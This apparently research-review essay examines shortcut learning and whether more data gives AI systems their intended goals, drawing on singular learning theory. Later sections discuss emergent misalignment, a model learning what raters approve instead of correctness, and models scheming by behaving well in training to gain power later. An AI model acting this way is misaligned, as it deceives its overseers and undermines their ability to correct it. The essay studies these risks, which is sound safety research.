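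In a Boolean product task, Qiu and colleagues found that before retraining, the last layer's weights on the units for the intended feature were on average 1.6 times as large as those on the units for the shortcut. Retraining on balanced data raised this ratio to 57. Retraining on the original, unbalanced data, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, raised it to 3.6. The original data contained no new evidence, so neither a shortage of examples nor a tie can fully explain the earlier weights.

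These results don't fit the picture of a network stuck in a pure shortcut phase, with the intended solution far away behind a barrier. The network already has separate units for both features, and refitting the last layer is logistic regression, whose loss has no separate minimum for the shortcut. So there is no barrier to cross and no complexity gap to put into the free energy formula.

The distinction between phases may still apply to the earlier layers, where the features form. Qiu and colleagues point out that networks trained on Waterbirds from random parameters don't learn the intended feature at all. Success on this dataset therefore depends heavily on pretraining on other photographs, and is weak evidence about whether a network would have left the shortcut by itself.

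Retraining helps less when the network has only partly learned the intended feature. On the cat-and-dog task, retraining raised the correlation with the intended feature from 0.38 to 0.55, compared with 0.70 for training on balanced data. On the hard staircase task, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.62, out of a possible 0.76. On UrbanCars, Yang and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 44.5% after retraining the last layer, compared with 75.2% for group DRO.

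### What developers must know first

Each method makes up for a different obstacle, and most of them need some knowledge of the shortcut:

| Method | What it changes | Obstacles it can address | Obstacles it leaves | What developers need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New counterexamples | Loss gap | Too little data, ties, weak gradients | Barriers | The shortcut and a source of counterexamples |
| Group DRO | Loss gap | Weak gradients | Ties, barriers, too few distinct exceptions | A group label for every training example |
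| Just Train Twice | Loss gap | Weak gradients | The same, and shortcuts not learned first | Group labels on a small validation set |
| Memorisation-guided selection | Loss gap | Weak gradients | The same as Just Train Twice | A shortcut learned first, but no group labels |
| Patterning | Complexity gap | Ties, and too little data in principle | Barriers | Trained examples of both solutions |
| Spectral decoupling | Path of training | Weak gradients | Ties, too little data | No group labels for training, but a way to tune the penalty |
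| Last-layer retraining | Path of training and loss gap | Weak gradients and barriers, if the feature already exists | Features the network never learned | A small balanced set |

*Just Train Twice* uses the validation labels to decide how long to train the first network and how many copies to make, and its experiments showed that these labels were essential. Someone has to know what the shortcut is before they can label even a small validation set.

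Yang and colleagues tested SPARE without this knowledge on ordinary photographs with no known shortcut. They trained an image network from random parameters and looked at the groups that SPARE formed during the first few passes through the data. Many insect pictures had a green leaf in the background, and the network was mistaking frogs on leaves for insects. Sampling the smaller groups more often raised accuracy on frogs with leaves behind them from 80.8% to 92.3%, and slightly improved accuracy on insects without leaves. SPARE grouped the pictures automatically, but a person had to look at them to recognise the leaf as a shortcut.

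## Will more data give AI systems the goals their developers intend?

Developers who can name a shortcut can usually find examples where it fails. But nobody has a full list of the shortcuts a general-purpose AI system could learn in place of its intended goals, so developers have to hope that enough good training data will rule them out anyway. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that training can miss the intended goal even when the data do rule out the alternatives.

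They imagine developers who supply a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, which together allow exactly one way of behaving. That behaviour has the lowest possible loss, and nothing ties with it. Training could still end up somewhere else if four claims hold:

1. Human values involve many contingent rules, edge cases and fine moral distinctions, so a network needs a complex solution to represent them accurately.
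2. A much simpler rule complies with the specification on most training inputs.
3. With a finite number of examples, a Bayesian learner can prefer the simpler rule even though it fits slightly worse.
4. Gradient descent resembles that learner closely enough to show the same preference.

Alignment researchers had discussed simplicity and misaligned goals for years, for example in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019). Singular learning theory adds a way to measure simplicity and predicts the sample size at which training should stop favoring the simpler rule.

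The claim about Bayesian learners follows from the free energy formula if the simple rule has its own local minimum and the constants don't cancel its advantage. The claim about gradient descent is a hypothesis that training favours, at a given step, the solution the posterior would favour at some sample size, and that this sample size grows as training continues. As their main evidence, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work by Carroll and colleagues in which transformers approached a simple solution before a complex one. This is modest support for a claim about human values, because the networks were small, the researchers knew both solutions in advance, and the simple solution was the one that worked on new tasks.

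Compression might make the problem worse. Developers often prune a finished network or round its weights to run it on a phone. This makes the network simpler but somewhat less accurate. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect compression to favour simpler, less aligned behaviour, but they offer no experiment that tests this.

### Common cases before rare ones

A system of values probably doesn't have a single critical sample size. Suppose, for illustration, that it consists of a simple main rule and many separate exceptions, each adding 5 to the complexity λ. By the formula for n*, ignoring constants, an ideal learner adopts each exception after about five examples of it. With a million training examples, it would learn the exceptions that come up at least once in about 200,000 examples, and with ten million, those that come up at least once in about two million.

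More data would bring the learner closer to the intended values, starting with the most common cases. But how often a case comes up has little to do with how much it matters. A case that occurs once in a hundred million examples barely affects the loss, even if a mistake there would be a disaster. Developers can correct for this by adding examples of such cases or giving them more weight, but only for cases they anticipate.

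### Undertrained, or held by a simpler policy?

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the argument to agents. It describes a standard view in which an agent's early policy is a rough version of its later one, and an agent that falls short of the best policy needs a better optimiser or more computation. On the alternative view, early and late policies can work in quite different ways, and a simpler policy may "screen" the best one because the simpler policy is Bayes-optimal for the number of episodes so far.

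The difference matters for safety guarantees, which usually assume that training gets near enough to an optimal policy, and that this policy is safe. Let ΔG be the largest regret that counts as near enough. The posterior can still favour a misaligned policy with slightly more regret than this if its λ is lower than the safe policy's by more than

$$\Delta G\,\frac{n}{\log n}$$

With returns between 0 and 1, the formula gives these thresholds:

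| Episodes | Complexity advantage needed with a regret of 0.01 | Complexity advantage needed with a regret of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 720 | about 0.7 |
| 1 billion | about 480,000 | about 480 |

A policy that fails completely in one episode out of 100,000 has a regret of 0.00001. To be favored after a billion episodes, it would need a simplicity advantage of only about 480, which is tiny for a network with billions of parameters. Although the exact figures depend on the arbitrary scale of the reward, more episodes reduce the regret a simpler policy can have and still be favored, but never to zero.

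There is little evidence that real agents get held by a simpler policy. In the gridworld, the corner-seeking phase lasted thousands of times longer than the formula allows, so a weak training signal explains it better. Under both explanations, more episodes should eventually help. Restarting training from the best policy could help distinguish the two explanations, as it could for classifiers, because an agent held by a simpler policy should drift back to it.

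### Three kinds of additional data

With enough data of the same kind, a Bayesian learner will eventually adopt the intended behaviour if that behaviour has lower loss than any other. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that with enough data "we will *get what we asked for*". But if another goal has exactly the same loss as the intended one, more of the same data only strengthens the learner's preference for the simpler of the two.

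Developers can't easily tell whether they have collected enough data, because nobody has measured the complexity gap for anything like a system of values. Looking at the weights may not tell them either. Watanabe argues in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) that a parameter in a singular model has no unique role, so inspecting the parameters can't show whether the model has learned what its designer intended.

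Examples where the shortcut fails are much more useful, but developers have to think of them, and that gets harder as AI systems take on work that developers understand less well.

Third, the labels or rewards may be wrong in exactly the cases that matter. Suppose human raters score a model's answers and approve a convincing mistake in 1% of the examples. The model can then fit every label by learning what raters approve, but not by learning to be correct. If the approval rule is more complex than the intended one by 10, the earlier calculation for shortcuts, with the roles reversed, implies that an ideal learner switches to the approval rule after about 13 of the bad labels. Until then, it keeps the intended goal because that goal is simpler.

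If the same raters label the difficult cases, collecting more of them would only speed up the switch. Random errors do less damage because no rule predicts them, but when raters consistently prefer long or confident answers, a model can learn the errors that result.

These cases cover a lot of current practice. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) points out that alignment techniques are mostly ordinary training techniques applied to different data. For example, developers use much the same methods to reward a model for solving mathematics problems as to reward it for giving answers that people prefer. He concludes that alignment is about choosing the right data. This overstates the role of data, because networks trained on the same ambiguous data can learn opposite rules with different random seeds.

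### Is the intended goal really the complex one?

Even if human values would take thousands of pages to describe in English, they needn't have a high λ in a particular network. For a pretrained model, the relevant measure is the extra complexity of acting on a concept that the network may already represent. A language model has to predict what people will call cruel or unfair to predict their writing. Acting on those concepts might then take only a small change, much as RoBERTa needed fewer exceptions to choose grammar over surface features after more pretraining.

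A mathematical result suggests the same, though only for linear policies. In Levine's one-dimensional coin problem, how the input encodes the scene determines whether such a policy learns to go right or to go to the coin, regardless of its random starting weights. Pretraining changes the encoding that later training uses, so it could make a previously difficult goal easy to learn.

Pretraining can also make unwanted goals easier to learn, since a model that represents honesty can presumably also represent what a hurried rater will approve. No one has measured whether pretraining helps more with intended goals or unwanted ones.

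A preference for simplicity can be useful. In the Bayesian theory, the expected error on fresh data from the same source is about λ/n, so among solutions that match the source exactly, the simplest should predict best. Hoogland argues more intuitively that a learner with little data is still uncertain about the right answer, so it makes sense to favour the simpler one.

Other goals could be simpler still. Langosco and colleagues compare agents to humans, whom evolution selected for genetic fitness but who care more about things like food and love. Complex environments contain many such sub-goals, which are often easier to optimise than the original goal. This makes it plausible that simpler alternatives exist, but it doesn't show that they would persist through training on data that counts against them.

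### General and narrow misalignment

Language models provide some evidence about which of two goals a network learns when both fit the data. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow area starts behaving badly in others. Betley and colleagues discovered this by training a model on insecure code, after which it sometimes gave harmful answers to ordinary remarks such as "I am bored". *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before that result was published had not expected it.

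A model trained on risky financial advice could learn to give bad financial advice or bad advice in general. The training examples all concern finance, so they don't distinguish between the two. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability.

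How well this supports the Bayesian account depends on how stability and efficiency are measured. If stability means that the loss stays low when the weights are disturbed, it is close to having a low λ. Efficiency is closer to the head start that a prior gives, or to a strong training signal, if it means reaching a low loss with a small change to the weights.

The general solution might be simpler because a model with the narrow solution has to recognise financial questions and behave differently on everything else. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* makes a similar but still speculative suggestion about power-seeking. For an agent trained in many environments, acquiring resources everywhere might be simpler than having a separate best policy for each one.

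Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrow solution by changing the path of training. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They then looked for runs that were better aligned than others despite a lower training loss. The largest such advantage shrank as they tested more answers, which suggests it was mostly noise. The runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima with the same problem. Either way, changing the schedule wasn't enough to find a narrow solution, at least for this model and dataset.

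But a preference for general solutions may not fully explain broad misalignment. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Both sets caused broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. It's hard to see how highly rated chemistry answers could teach a generally bad disposition. A more natural explanation is that further training partly overwrites a model's earlier safety training, whatever the new data contain.

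The misalignment was also uneven, with some questions getting much more harmful answers than others. The model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores. A "general" solution may therefore affect some questions more than others, depending on what the model learned earlier.

The strongest criticism comes from Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. Just 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model, which then stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

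An experiment on learning good and bad goals contained a length shortcut. Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier papers claimed. But they reproduced the basic effect, so their criticism applies more to claims about how quickly the misalignment appears and disappears.

If general dispositions are easier to learn than narrow ones, that could help developers. A general tendency to be honest might be simpler than a long list of situations in which to be honest, which would count against the claim that the intended goal is always more complex than the proxy. But a general tendency to please the rater might be simple for the same reason.

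### Does an early goal persist?

Training is path-dependent if the order of events affects the outcome. The Bayesian posterior depends on which examples the learner has seen, not on their order, so strong path dependence would count against the Bayesian account. It could also be bad for developers, since an early proxy goal might persist long after the data favour another goal.

*Scheming AIs* (2023) asks whether a model might behave well in training in order to gain power later. In some versions of this worry, the model can protect its current goal by behaving well, so the goal "crystallizes". In others, training selects strongly for simple goals. *Scheming AIs* notes that these assumptions conflict, because if training keeps simplifying a goal however well the model behaves, the model can't preserve the goal and has less reason to pretend. It also doubts predictions about very simple goals,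 partly because they ignore the path that training takes.

Brown and Young (2026) report the most direct experiments in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach one kind of object in a maze, such as a black diamond, then trained them for another 3 million steps to reach a different one, such as a red cross. They then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. The researchers scored each object using some of the pairs, and these scores predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the others.

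Agents still valued the shape and colour of their first goal after the second stage of training, even when the second goal had neither. If the two goals shared a feature, such as a cross shape, the agents came to value that feature more and learned to value the new colour much less than they otherwise would have. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation. Training on two goals with a shared feature in the opposite order could change the agents' final preferences considerably, which a posterior over the combined data can't explain.

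But this doesn't show that an early goal survives evidence against it. Each training maze here contained only one object, so an agent that still liked diamonds lost no reward while it learned to reach crosses. A stricter experiment would put the old and new objects in the same maze and reward only the new one. Brown and Young did train other agents with unrewarded objects present, mainly to build a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. The model represents an agent by a few numbers and simulates how training changes them. Its accuracy suggests that path dependence can be fairly predictable.

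Training history can also leave traces that ordinary tests don't reveal. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of image networks from identical weights on the same tasks in opposite orders, then gave both the same further training. The networks reached similar accuracy, but their internal representations still differed after 50,000 shared updates. The difference was somewhat smaller when the networks used units that pass a weak signal for negative inputs instead of none, so switched-off units may be part of the cause. It is unknown whether such traces would affect behaviour in new situations.

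A new goal might take over without the old one disappearing. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found that a maze-solving agent pursued several goals depending on the context, and that changing a single internal activation could steer which one it followed. In an agent like this, more data could change when each goal takes effect while leaving all of them in the network, so whether training has replaced the proxy with the intended goal may be the wrong question.

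### Can developers manage without a theory?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that trial and error will be enough, as it has been for most of machine learning. They respond with the history of steam engines, which engineers improved by tinkering until higher pressures led to fatal accidents. Engineers needed thermodynamics to understand the engines properly, and the researchers expect AI to need a similar theory once systems operate far outside their training conditions.

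The history doesn't support them as clearly as they suggest. Hoogland's more detailed account of the same story starts with a boiler explosion in Norwich in 1817 that killed ten people. A parliamentary committee responded by recommending wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, decades before anyone worked out thermodynamics. For AI developers, the closest equivalent to a pressure test may be a large set of cases in which the intended goal and its likely proxies lead to different behaviour.
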